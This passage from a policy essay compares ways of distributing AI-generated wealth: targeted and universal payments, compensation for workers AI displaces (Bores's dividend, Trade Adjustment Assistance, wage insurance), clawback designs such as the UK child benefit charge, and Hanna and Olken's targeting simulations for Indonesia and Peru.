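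The wording may also have increased support for targeting. People answering the budget question had to assume that money is short, which a defender of universal payment would dispute. In the Project's paraphrase, the alternative was "spreading thin", which few people would choose for its own sake.

The answers about cash are harder to reconcile. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. Asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services. At least 57% of the sample (67% minus 10%) must therefore have chosen cash from the fund but not for their community.

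The Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to deliver them. About 56% of respondents distrusted their government, and corruption was the most common worry about an AI fund. The explanation is plausible, but the two questions differed in other ways. One was about the respondent's own community, and the other was about a distant institution that could more easily send money than run a clinic. The fund question also grouped public services with government grants, which probably put off people who distrust governments. Asking about clinics run by a charity would help separate distrust of governments from a real preference for cash.

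The sample is also a poor guide to world opinion. The Project recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and 67% were under 35. Nearly everyone in extreme poverty lacks the reliable internet access needed to take part, so the survey mostly records what better-off people think the poor should get. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes considering the issues and vote on one another's answers, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. That may make their answers more considered than those in an ordinary poll, but it also makes them less typical.

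Other surveys found wide support for equal payments when they asked about a specific plan. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* found that strong majorities of 40,680 people surveyed in 20 countries backed a global carbon price that would fund equal cash transfers. In further surveys of 8,000 people in five rich countries, three-quarters of the Europeans and half of the Americans supported the plan, even knowing what it would cost them. That plan had its own source of money, whereas the AI survey asked people to divide a budget that was too small. In the United States, Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports on a July 2026 poll, but people who want a share for themselves can also want poorer people to get a larger one.

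### Error, stigma and weak support

Defenders of targeting can reply that the practical objections to it (wrongful rejections, stigma and weak political support) all concern things that can be measured, and that much of the dispute can be addressed by comparing how many dollars reach the poorest people under each design, year after year. In the village, the test directs 60% of the money to the poorest 20 households, while universal payment gives them 20%. The targeted budget could therefore fall to a third of the universal one before those households, taken together, were worse off. Records of past programmes can help show whether real tests do as well and whether voters cut targeted budgets that deeply.

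Stigma is harder to measure, because take-up rates reflect the shame that stops people from applying but not the shame of those who apply anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff called this "shameful revelation" in a 1998 essay, *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*. He had in mind people who must convince an official that they can't find work when everyone else seems to find it easily. Mass unemployment caused by AI might reduce that shame, since being out of work would no longer suggest a personal failing. But requiring people to prove that a machine had made their skills worthless could bring it back.

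Measurement also can't show how much a wrongful rejection matters. On the efficiency view, larger payments to other families can outweigh the harm to a poor mother whom the formula rejects. If she has a right to help because she is badly off, their gains don't make up for her loss.

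## The case for paying workers whom AI displaces

An insurance claims adjuster on $70,000 a year loses her job to an AI system and finds another at $45,000. She isn't poor, so a programme for the neediest would probably reject her, and a universal payment of $1,000 would replace only 4% of the $25,000 a year she has lost. Supporters of a third position think AI money should go first to people like her. Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but these supporters want the winners to actually pay the compensation.

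Displaced workers' losses can be large and long-lasting. Dynan and colleagues review research showing that laid-off workers often earn less for years, and cite a 2026 estimate that the long-term loss is larger when technology caused the layoff. A decade after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Men who lost long-held jobs were much more likely to die in the following year, and some of the extra risk remained two decades later. Places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally recovered their employment, but newcomers took nearly all the new jobs.

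But compensation for loss favours people who had more to lose. The adjuster would receive money while earning $45,000, and a cleaner who has never earned more than $30,000 would get nothing. It is also hard to explain why the adjuster deserves more than a neighbour who lost an identical job because of bad management.

### Alex Bores's AI dividend

In April 2026 Alex Bores, who was then running for Congress, released a plan for an AI dividend. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* quotes a policy memo that calls it a payment that "kicks in if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three possible triggers:

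- a sustained fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job
- wage compression in the sectors that AI affects
- rapid productivity growth from AI without matching growth in jobs

Once the economy met these thresholds, the money would go to "direct payments to Americans", to retraining and education, and to public oversight of AI. Bores does not limit the payments to people who have lost a job, so displacement would determine when payments start but not who receives them. He likewise told Zeballos-Roig (2025), in *AI is coming for jobs. This Democrat wants universal basic income*, that a universal basic income would be "part of that solution". His article gives no payment amount and no figure for any threshold.

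Bores compares the dividend to fire insurance, but a fire insurer pays only the family whose house burned down. His plan works more like index insurance, which pays every insured farmer in a district when rainfall drops below a set level. This is cheap and quick because nobody has to inspect the fields, but a farmer whose crop fails in a wet year gets nothing. Similarly, the adjuster would get nothing if she lost her job before the national figures triggered payments, and after that she would get the same cheque as a surgeon whose income had not changed.

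The triggers could also go off for the wrong reasons. American labour force participation has fallen since about 2000, largely because the population is ageing. The productivity trigger could start payments when nobody had lost a job, and statisticians would have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that raises productivity.

Bores would fund the dividend with a tax on tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), changes to how AI investment is taxed, and warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) in the leading AI companies. He would set that price high enough that the warrants paid off only if the companies became wildly successful at replacing human labour, which is when he expects people to need the money most. But if competition keeps AI cheap, the warrants may not pay off then. AI could replace millions of clerks while the companies earned modest profits,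 and the token tax would have to fund most of the dividend.

Bores lost his primary in June to Micah Lasher, according to the Associated Press' *Mamdani proves his power in New York House races* (2026), so he won't be in Congress next year to introduce the plan. A House bill by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee uses a simpler trigger. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), it would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raises more, and increase the rates as unemployment rises above 5%. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. The government already publishes the unemployment rate every month, and the tax would respond to a rise in unemployment whatever its cause.

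### Proving that AI took the job

Other proposals would pay only people whom AI has displaced. The clearest example from 2026 is the *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act*, a five-year measure that Assemblyman William Moen introduced in June. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* reports that it would give these workers an extra 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, doubling the usual maximum. In *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposes similar insurance for job losses "directly related to automation".

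Congress has been more cautious. The bipartisan bill described in PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would only order a study of how to design adjustment assistance for AI, and the U.S. House's discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), also proposes a study. Since 1 October, Connecticut has required employers to state in mass-layoff notices whether AI or other technology played a part, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*.

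Some job losses are easy to attribute to AI, such as when a company installs a chatbot and dismisses its customer support team. But suppose a translation agency closes because a rival uses AI and charges half as much. The agency never bought an AI system, and its accounts show only that customers left. Its translators also lost their jobs to AI, but they would need evidence from the rival's business to prove it.

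A graduate looking for the kind of junior job that firms have stopped creating has even less proof of displacement, with no former employer and no layoff notice. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes a California bill that would make employers report when they permanently stop hiring for roles that AI has replaced. Such reports could show how many openings had disappeared, but not which applicants would have filled them.

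Who qualifies would depend heavily on the wording of the test. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason for their layoff. It also cites the layoff tracker SkillSyncer, which had recorded 267 rounds of job cuts by July, 56% of them with AI or automation as a stated contributing cause. The two figures cover different groups of workers, but they suggest that requiring AI to be the primary cause could exclude almost everyone, while requiring only that it contributed could admit workers from more than half of the recorded rounds.

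Employers' own accounts would not settle whether AI caused a layoff. An executive who wants to impress investors may attribute layoffs to AI when weak sales caused them, and one who faces a tax on displacement would probably blame weak sales instead. New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey proposed such a tax but dropped it because she had no good answer for where the money should go. The legislature then passed her bill as a reporting requirement, and critics objected that even this asks employers for numbers they can't reliably produce. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* raises the same doubt about federal bills and recommends strengthening existing support such as unemployment insurance.

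### Sixty years of paying for trade losses

The United States has tried to compensate people for one particular cause of job loss. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, and has usually renewed it alongside laws that opened the country to more trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021) describes how workers qualified:

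1. A group of workers, or their employer, union or state, petitioned the Labor Department.
2. An investigator checked whether the jobs had moved abroad or whether competing imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Workers at a certified firm's suppliers could also qualify.
3. If the department certified the group, each worker then applied separately for benefits at a local job centre.

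The main benefit was free training. Workers who enrolled could also collect weekly income support after their unemployment benefits ran out, for up to 130 weeks in all. People aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead claim wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years.

Investigators of trade cases had evidence that investigators of AI cases would lack. Customs officers record imports, and a factory's customers can say whether they switched to a foreign supplier, but nobody records whether a clerk or an AI system processed each of a rival's invoices.

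Even with better evidence, investigators disagreed about similar cases, and some approved more petitions than others. The economist Benjamin Hyman used these differences in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* to measure what the programme achieved. Because the department assigned petitions to investigators almost at random, workers with lenient investigators were more likely to get help but otherwise much like workers with strict ones.

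Suppose lenient investigators approve 70% of petitions and strict ones 60%, and that workers with lenient investigators earn $5,000 more on average over the next ten years. Only one worker in ten is approved because of a lenient investigator, so the gain from approval is $5,000 divided by 0.1, or $50,000. Hyman's actual estimate, from records of about 300,000 workers, was also about $50,000 in extra earnings over ten years, though the annual gain had faded away by the end of the decade. He suggested that technology kept changing the skills employers wanted. If so, training might lose its value faster in an AI shock. His method measures the benefit for borderline groups, which some investigators would approve and others reject, so the clearest victims of trade may have gained more or less.

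Hyman's result shows that the help was worth having, but not how many people got it. Programme records can't give the exclusion error, because they leave out affected workers who never petitioned. Public spending in the places that imports hit hardest gives a rough indication. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, public transfers rose by about $58 a year per resident:

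| Programme | Extra spending per resident |
|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 |
| Retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |

Trade Adjustment Assistance supplied about 0.4% of the extra public money that followed the import shock, while disability and retirement benefits together supplied 80 times as much. The comparison overstates the failure of adjustment assistance somewhat, because a disability pension can last for decades, far longer than a training course. Still, it suggests that most of the public cost of the shock went through programmes unrelated to trade. Disability insurance is a poor substitute for adjustment assistance, since recipients generally lose it if they return to substantial work.

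Trade Adjustment Assistance also depended on Congress renewing it. In July 2021, temporary rules expired and service workers lost their eligibility, leaving only people who made goods. A call-centre worker whose job moved to India in 2020 could have qualified, but one whose job moved in early 2022 could not. On 1 July 2022 the programme stopped certifying anyone. By 9 December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting, and the U.S. Department of Labor could not legally investigate them, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program* (2024). The department closed its online filing system in May 2025, although its website still gives a fax number for petitions.

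### Insurance that ignores the cause

In most American states, unemployment insurance pays a laid-off worker about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Dynan and colleagues see two advantages in an AI shock: the programme already exists, and nobody has to determine why a person lost their job. But it doesn't cover some groups, such as many gig workers, and the systems that run it need modernising.

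Its greater weakness is that 26 weeks may be too short for people whose whole occupation is shrinking and who need new skills. Governments could pay benefits for longer, but unemployed people search harder as their benefits run out, so this would probably also keep some people unemployed for longer. That effect matters less when jobs are scarce, and one study that Dynan and colleagues cite concludes that benefits should be more generous at those times.

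Unemployment insurance also stops when a worker takes a new job, even at much lower pay. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay. Under the trade programme's formula, someone who went from $48,000 a year to $36,000 would have received $6,000 a year until the total reached the $10,000 limit. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers old enough to qualify with others slightly too young. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time out of work. By their estimate, the programme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts.

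Wage insurance might encourage people to settle for bad jobs, though an earlier paper by Hyman and others found little difference in long-run earnings, which suggests that the quicker return to work did not trap people in low pay. But the evidence comes from a small programme in an economy with plenty of vacancies. If millions of people used wage insurance to compete for a shrinking number of jobs, many would take jobs that others would have found, and the savings could disappear.

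Congress could offer wage insurance to everyone who is laid off, but that would cost more and would subsidise ordinary job changes in thriving industries. As a middle course, Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting it to structural job losses, identified by mass layoffs, shrinking occupations or large pay cuts. A bill that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July applies a similar idea to retraining. Under the U.S. Senate's text of the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, no worker has to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of their difficulties. The Labor Secretary would instead use indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records and hiring trends to identify priority groups, which include recent graduates and entry-level workers who face weak hiring. The bill would mainly fund training, with only limited help for living costs.

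### Who would go without

The seven people below show how the plans would work in practice. The column for Bores's dividend assumes that the payments have already started.

| Person | Proof that AI caused the loss | Unemployment insurance | Warner's fund | Bores's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent whom a chatbot replaced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translator whose agency lost clients to a rival with AI | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
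| Freelance illustrator whose commissions dried up | Probably not | Usually not | Probably | Yes |
| Graduate whom no firm has hired | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shop worker laid off when the owner retired | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Surgeon whose income has not changed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Call-centre worker in Manila whom an American company's chatbot replaced | No | No | No | No |

Bores's dividend reaches the most people because it pays them almost regardless of loss, so each payment is small. In one scenario from Dynan and colleagues, AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any given time. A fund of $30 billion a year could give each of them $10,000, while the same money would give every US resident about $88. Compensation therefore has a strong advantage over a universal payment if officials can find the people AI keeps out of work. Requiring proof that AI was the cause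 would probably exclude most of the 3 million, since they would include many translators, illustrators and graduates as well as the support agents.

The trade programme's group petitions would also work poorly for workers displaced by AI. They worked best when a factory closed and hundreds of people lost their jobs for the same reason. Dynan and colleagues expect AI to spread job losses across the country and across occupations, so an accounting firm might lay off three clerks this year and two the next, too few for a union or employer to bother filing a petition. Many of the workers they consider most at risk have clerical and administrative jobs, often in the service industries that the trade programme had stopped covering.

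Foreign workers would get nothing from any of these plans, although American AI companies sell their systems worldwide. A Filipino call-centre worker may have served American customers for years, but she has no American employer to report her layoff and no vote in American elections. A global fund could pay her, but it would have to either verify her job loss from abroad or pay everyone in her position.

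Compensation also becomes harder to define over time. A programme that replaces part of workers' lost wages can calculate the adjuster's loss from her old salary. But twenty years after AI took over most claims work, nearly all the people without jobs might never have worked in claims, or possibly in any office, so they would have no lost salary on which to base a payment.

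## Paying everyone and taxing part of it back

Bores's dividend, like any universal payment, would go to a surgeon whose income AI had not affected. Whether this wastes money depends on her taxes. If they rise by more than the payment, she helps to fund the scheme despite receiving it. Some economists conclude that the choice between universal and targeted payments is partly an illusion, because a government that can tax people can get the same result either way.

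### The same result from both plans

Suppose the government pays everyone *b* dollars a year and adds a flat tax at rate *t* on all income. Someone who earns *y* dollars receives *b* and pays *t* × *y*, so her net gain is *b* − *t* × *y*. The gain is zero at an income of *b*/*t*, the break-even point. People who earn less than that gain money overall, and people who earn more lose money.

Now suppose the government pays only people below the break-even point. It gives *b* to someone with no income and reduces the payment by *t* for every dollar earned, so a person who earns *y* receives *b* − *t* × *y*, as before. The payment reaches zero at an income of *b*/*t*, and the government taxes only income above that point, again at rate *t*. A person who earns more than *b*/*t* pays *t* × (*y* − *b*/*t*), or *t* × *y* − *b*, which is the same as her net payment under the universal plan. Each person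 therefore has the same income under both plans and loses the same share of the next dollar she earns.

With a payment of $6,000 and a tax of 20%, the break-even income is $30,000. Under the universal plan, someone who earns $10,000 receives $6,000 and pays $2,000 in tax, for a gain of $4,000. Under the targeted plan, she receives $4,000 and pays nothing. Someone who earns $50,000 receives $6,000 and pays $10,000 under the universal plan, for a loss of $4,000. Under the targeted plan, he pays 20% of the $20,000 he earns above the break-even point, which is also $4,000.

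In *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)*, Mankiw (2019) describes asking a group of undergraduates to choose between two such plans. One paid $1,000 a month to people with no income, withdrew 20 cents for each dollar they earned, and taxed income above $60,000 a year at 20%. The other paid everyone $1,000 a month and taxed all income at 20%. The plans leave everyone with the same net income, and Mankiw calls the difference "only a matter of framing". More than 90% of the students preferred the first, targeted plan, partly because they saw no reason to send money to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos.

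The financial journalist Felix Salmon made the same mistake when he objected to basic income because much of an extra $1,500 a month would end up in his wine fridge. The American tax lawyers Fleischer and Hemel replied in *The Architecture of a Basic Income* that Salmon reportedly earned more than $400,000 in 2017, so the tax rise that paid for the scheme would leave him tens of thousands of dollars worse off. They describe one plan in three ways, as a universal payment with a surtax, as a payment that shrinks with income, and as a negative income tax, the name Milton Friedman gave to the idea in 1962. The government could add a line to the tax return on which high earners "pay back" the money, but Fleischer and Hemel see no reason to do so except to satisfy voters who object to paying billionaires.

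### Why the universal plan looks so expensive

Applying the $6,000 payment and 20% tax to five people shows how much the size of the budget can differ:

| Income | Universal: payment | Universal: tax | Targeted: payment | Targeted: tax | Net effect of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $0 | +$6,000 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $0 | +$4,000 |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
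| $50,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $4,000 | −$4,000 |
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $6,000 | −$6,000 |
| **Total** | **$30,000** | **$30,000** | **$10,000** | **$10,000** | **$0** |

The universal plan spends $30,000, three times as much as the targeted plan, to move the same $10,000 from the two highest earners to the two lowest. The people who receive the other $20,000 pay it back in tax.

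Chang, Han and Kim (2023), in *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, prove that with a flat tax the targeted version always has the smaller budget. They then simulate an economy resembling that of the United States and pay every household 20% of average income. The universal version costs 15.4% of GDP and the targeted version 3.8%, with identical results for every household. So comparing the gross cost of a basic income with the cost of a means-tested benefit means comparing a figure from before the tax comes back with one from after. But the gross figure still matters in politics, because a finance minister who has promised to hold down taxes or public spending can't easily explain that three-quarters of the increase is paid out and then taxed back.

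In the simulation, both versions lower output by the same amount, about 13% compared with no programme, because the 20% tax discourages work and saving and the payment gives people less need to do either.

A targeted plan can also take money back from the poor at a higher rate than it taxes everyone else. In the simulation, the best design takes back about 25% of earnings from roughly the poorer half of households and taxes income above that level at 8%. Its welfare gain is worth 0.47% of consumption, slightly more than the 0.41% from the best universal payment with a flat tax. A universal payment could match that gain if the government taxed people's first earnings at 25% and later ones at 8%, though few politicians would want to defend lower tax rates on higher incomes.

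### Clawback and the reward for working

A payment that shrinks as income rises acts as a tax on extra earnings, as it did on the cleaner's extra shifts. The tax rate is the size of the payment divided by the range of income over which it disappears. Withdrawing $6,000 over $30,000 of income takes 20 cents from each extra dollar, and withdrawing it over $12,000 takes 50 cents.

A payment that stops entirely at one income creates a cliff. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposed $500 a month for every working adult who earns less than $50,000. Fleischer and Hemel note that earning the 50,001st dollar would cost a recipient $6,000, and that two people on $26,000 each would lose $12,000 a year between them by marrying. Their own plan also pays $6,000 a year but recovers it through a surtax of about 10% on everyone, so a single person breaks even at $60,000. This avoids the cliff, but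 many more people face the extra tax. For a payment of a given size, a lower tax rate has to apply to more people.

Which is better depends partly on how people respond. *Optimal Income Transfer Programs* (Saez, 2000) presents a model that distinguishes people who adjust how many hours they work from people who decide whether to work at all. If most people adjust their hours, the best design in the model is a substantial guaranteed income that the government withdraws at a high rate. Low earners will work somewhat less, but they earn little, so little output is lost. If most people are deciding whether to work, that design is a bad one because it reduces the gain from taking a job. With a $6,000 guarantee and a 50% withdrawal rate, a job that pays $10,000 would raise a person's income by only $5,000. In that case, the best design in the model is a small guarantee and a subsidy for low wages,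 like the US Earned Income Tax Credit.

He thought the evidence suggested that low earners respond to incentives more by deciding whether to work than by changing their hours. With realistic numbers, his model gives a moderate guarantee, low tax rates on the first few thousand dollars of earnings, and substantial withdrawal after that. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) summarises the result as a rule that the tax system should include a universal payment only if the response in hours is larger than the response in whether people work. Neither result favours a plan labelled universal over one labelled targeted, since either can supply the guarantee. A wage subsidy is useful only where there are jobs, so if AI eliminated much low-paid work, the case for a larger guarantee would presumably become stronger.

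### The British child benefit charge

Since January 2013 the United Kingdom has paid child benefit to families and then recovered it from better-off ones through the High Income Child Benefit Charge. The charge now starts when the higher-earning partner's income passes £60,000. That partner repays 1% of the family's child benefit for every £200 above the threshold, and all of it at £80,000. *High income child benefit charge*, guidance from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, gives the example of a couple, Chris and Paul. Chris receives £3,148 a year in child benefit and Paul earns £65,000. Paul is 25 steps of £200 over the threshold, so he repays 25%, or £787.

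For a family with two children, the child benefit charge takes about 11p of each extra pound earned between £60,000 and £80,000. With income tax and national insurance, the total rate is 53%, or up to 68% for a parent who is also repaying student loans, according to Economics Observatory's *Why do some people in the UK face marginal tax rates*. With three children, the rate is 58% before any student loan, according to Tax Policy Associates' *The Budget 2025 tax calculator*. A parent on £70,000 therefore keeps less of a pay rise than someone earning £1 million, who pays 47% on an extra pound. Until April 2024 the charge applied over a narrower band, from £50,000 to £60,000, which made the extra rate about twice as high.

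Parents can respond by refusing overtime or moving to a four-day week. They can also pay more into a pension, which reduces the income counted for the charge without reducing their work. The clearest sign of such behaviour is at £100,000, a harsher threshold where parents of young children lose free childcare. That loss can cost a London family with two small children £20,000 a year, and Economics Observatory reports that taxpayers bunch just below the threshold. But the government also starts to withdraw the tax-free allowance there, so childcare does not explain all of the bunching.

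Many families avoid the charge by registering for child benefit but opting out of the payments, so in practice much of the clawback works like a means test that families apply to themselves. *Child Benefit Statistics* (2026), published by HMRC, the British tax authority, reports that 685,000 families had opted out by August 2025. HMRC estimates that 310,000 people owed the charge for the 2024–25 tax year, a total of £360 million.

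Others don't claim at all. The share of eligible children for whom someone claims fell from 97% in 2012 to 87% in 2025, and HMRC thinks the charge is the likely reason. A family that doesn't claim can also miss out on state pension credits, which a parent at home with a young child can earn through the claim. If a parent's income later falls, the family has to start a claim before it gets any money, which is one of the problems universal payment is supposed to avoid.

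The charge also differs from the simple algebra because it depends on one person's income, while the benefit supports a household. A single earner on £80,000 repays everything, but a couple earning £59,000 each, £118,000 in total, repay nothing. The government estimates that using household income would cost up to £1.4 billion unless some families who now escape the charge lost out, according to a written answer from the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (Parallel Parliament, *High Income Child Benefit Tax Charge*, 2026).

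A gentler method is to count the benefit as ordinary taxable income, as Britain once did with family allowances, the forerunner of child benefit. If the benefit is £1,000, a parent who owes no income tax keeps all of it, a 20% taxpayer keeps £800 and a 40% taxpayer keeps £600. Nobody faces a higher rate on extra earnings unless the benefit pushes them into the next tax band. But the government gets back less than half of what it pays even the richest families.

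### Where the match breaks down

A government needs to know people's incomes both to tax a universal payment back and to shrink a targeted payment as income rises. Hanna and Olken cite estimates that 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earn too little to owe income tax. A universal payment there would give a family near the bottom the same net gain as a family at the 70th percentile, and the few people who do pay income tax would have to pay much more. Their simulations favour a proxy means test under these conditions.

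Sales taxes can recover part of the money, because people who spend more pay more. The net gain is then *b* minus *t* times spending, which is the earlier formula with spending in place of income. A sales tax usually takes a similar share from everyone, so the government has little room to tax the poorest less, though many poor people buy from small traders who charge no tax.

A universal payment reaches someone who lost her job last week, while a payment based on last year's tax return may not. For a targeted payment to respond as quickly, officials would have to follow people's incomes throughout the year. Fleischer and Hemel estimate that an American scheme with fortnightly payments would mean tracking 314 million people, so they propose paying everyone and adjusting for income through the annual tax return.

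The British government adopted a version of this for the Winter Fuel Payment, which gives most pensioner households £200. In 2024 it restricted the payment to pensioners on means-tested benefits, but in June 2025 it decided to pay all pensioners again and recover the money from those with incomes above £35,000. The UK government's *Nine million pensioners to receive Winter Fuel Payments this winter* puts the cost of this change at £1.25 billion, which is £450 million less than letting everyone keep the payment. Nobody has to apply, so poor pensioners who haven't claimed another benefit no longer miss out.

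However, HMRC's *Pensioners urged to be alert to Winter Fuel Payment scams* (2026) explains that recovery began in April 2026, months after the payments, and that almost two million people would repay, typically at about £17 a month. A pensioner whose income has since fallen still repays on the basis of the earlier year. A pensioner who lives alone and goes £1 over the limit owes the full £200, which creates a small cliff. HMRC's guidance page *PAYE14020* describes the recovery as an income tax charge equal to the payment, in effect a 100% tax on one benefit, although the payment itself remains tax-free.

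A government may also drop its plan to recover the money. In 2022 Britain planned a £200 rebate on energy bills that households would repay over several years. OBR's *May 2022 cost of living support package* (2022), from the country's budget watchdog, records that ministers cancelled the repayment, which would have brought in £1.2 billion a year for five years. That repayment was not aimed at the rich, but a universal AI payment that relied on later taxes would run the same risk, because the popular payment would come before the unpopular tax.

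### When the payer cannot tax, or does not need to

All of this assumes that the payer is a government that can also tax. A company bound by the Windfall Clause can't tax the people it pays, and neither can a foundation or the international fund that Yelizarova proposes. If such a fund pays everyone, it can't recover the share that goes to the rich. National governments could tax the payments, but they would keep the revenue. Alaskans, for example, owe federal income tax on their oil dividend, and that money goes to the federal government, not back to the fund. An international fund would need an agreement with each country to get any of the money back. For payers that can't tax, the choice between universal and targeted payments therefore affects how much the rich keep.

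A government that pays from AI profits without raising anyone's tax rates also faces a real choice between equal and targeted payments. Suppose it has $10,000 in company dividends to share among the five people in the earlier example. An equal split gives each of them $2,000. The targeted formula gives $6,000 to the person with no income, $4,000 to the one who earns $10,000, and nothing to the others. The person with no income gets three times as much under the targeted formula, but the targeted payment falls by 20 cents for each extra dollar earned by anyone who earns less than $30,000, while the equal payment stays the same.

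The government could still turn a universal payment into the targeted one, but it would have to pay everyone $6,000 and tax the first $30,000 of everyone's income at 20% to raise the missing $20,000. It would then lose the main advantage of paying from a fund, which is that no tax rate has to rise. How much this advantage matters depends on what else the government would do with the money. If it would otherwise have cut income tax, paying a dividend keeps tax rates higher than they would have been.

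### Extra money inside a universal scheme

A payer that can't tax the rich can still pay everyone and add extra for people in need. The American political scientist Theda Skocpol argued for this in *Sustainable Social Policy*, published in The American Prospect. In her reading of American history, programmes only for the poor had generally been underfunded, demeaning and hard to sustain politically, whereas some broad programmes had lasted and given poorer people extra help without stigma. She called this pattern "targeting within universalism". *Targeting within universalism* (2020), a journal article, quotes her definition of it as universal programmes with room for "extra benefits and services that disproportionately help less privileged people without stigmatizing them".

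US Social Security, for example, pays a pension to nearly everyone with a long enough working life, but it replaces a larger share of a low earner's wages than of a high earner's. The formula does this automatically, so low earners don't have to prove that they are poor.

An AI dividend could follow the same pattern, with an equal payment to every resident and a supplement for disabled people or for each child. A global fund could pay a small sum everywhere and a larger one in the poorest countries, and would need to know only where people live. A supplement based on income would bring back the test and its mistakes. But a family that the test wrongly rejected would still get the equal payment, while the eight poor households that the village's formula turned away got nothing.

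## How the size of the fund changes the answer

When the fund is fixed, each dollar spent on a supplement for poor families comes out of the equal payment. How much should go to the neediest depends partly on how accurately officials can identify them. It also depends on how large the fund is compared with what people already live on, which gets much less attention. This choice matters most when the payer can't tax the money back from the rich.

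### Narrow and wide programmes on the same budget

Hanna and Olken compared narrow and wide programmes using surveys from 2010 and 2011, which covered 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. The surveys recorded what each household consumed, and also the traits that each government uses in its proxy means test. The simulation had four steps:

1. They split each country's households at random into two halves.
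2. In one half, they fitted a formula that predicts consumption per person from 82 traits in Indonesia and 72 in Peru.
3. They applied the formula to the other half, where they could check its predictions against actual consumption.
4. They divided a fixed budget equally among all households below a cut-off in predicted consumption, and calculated total welfare for every possible cut-off. The highest cut-off included everyone, which made the payment universal.

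The formulas explained between 53% and 66% of the variation in consumption. Indonesia's budget of $1.83 billion a year matched that of a temporary cash payment the government had used to offset rises in fuel prices, and Peru's budget of $274 million matched that of a monthly payment to poor mothers.

To compare the cut-offs, Hanna and Olken added up each household's welfare as

(*y* + *b*)^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

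where *y* is consumption per person, *b* is the payment, and ρ (rho) plays the same role as η did earlier. They set ρ at 3, so an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. At the British Treasury's 1.3, it would be worth about two and a half times as much. Their conclusions were similar at 1, which is the logarithmic case, and at 5.

| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
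| Households the programme is meant for | 33% | 28% |
| Coverage that gives the most welfare | about 19% | about 18% |
| Exclusion error at that coverage | 58.2% | 52.4% |
| Inclusion error at that coverage | about 26% | about 26% |

Hanna and Olken report inclusion errors of 7.4% and 6.4% because they divide by the number of households the programme is meant to leave out. The errors in the table are shares of recipients, as in the village example.

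The best programme in both countries therefore misses more than half of the households it is for. A higher cut-off would include more of them but shrink each payment. The Indonesian programme gave about $100 a year to roughly a third of households. The same money would come to about $33 each if every household got it, or about $175 each if only the 19% did. In the American Economic Association's interview with the two economists, *Targeting poverty* (2018), Olken said of targeting compared with a universal payment, "You're actually excluding more of the people in need." But he added that those who do get money get much more of it.

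Even fairly inaccurate targeting did better than a universal payment. Indonesia's actual programme in 2008 had an inclusion error of about 34% on Hanna and Olken's measure, far above the best level, and they still judged it better than paying everyone. They also added the money saved on surveys to the universal payment's budget, but this increased it by only 0.8% in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

The drawback is unequal treatment of similar people. Hanna and Olken compared each household with others within five percentiles of its income. With cut-offs in the middle of the range, one household qualified and the other didn't about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. Those averages include rich households, nearly all of which a programme correctly leaves out, so they probably understate the problem among the poor. At the best Indonesian cut-off, 42% of the intended households get the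 money, so two of them chosen at random would get different results almost half the time.

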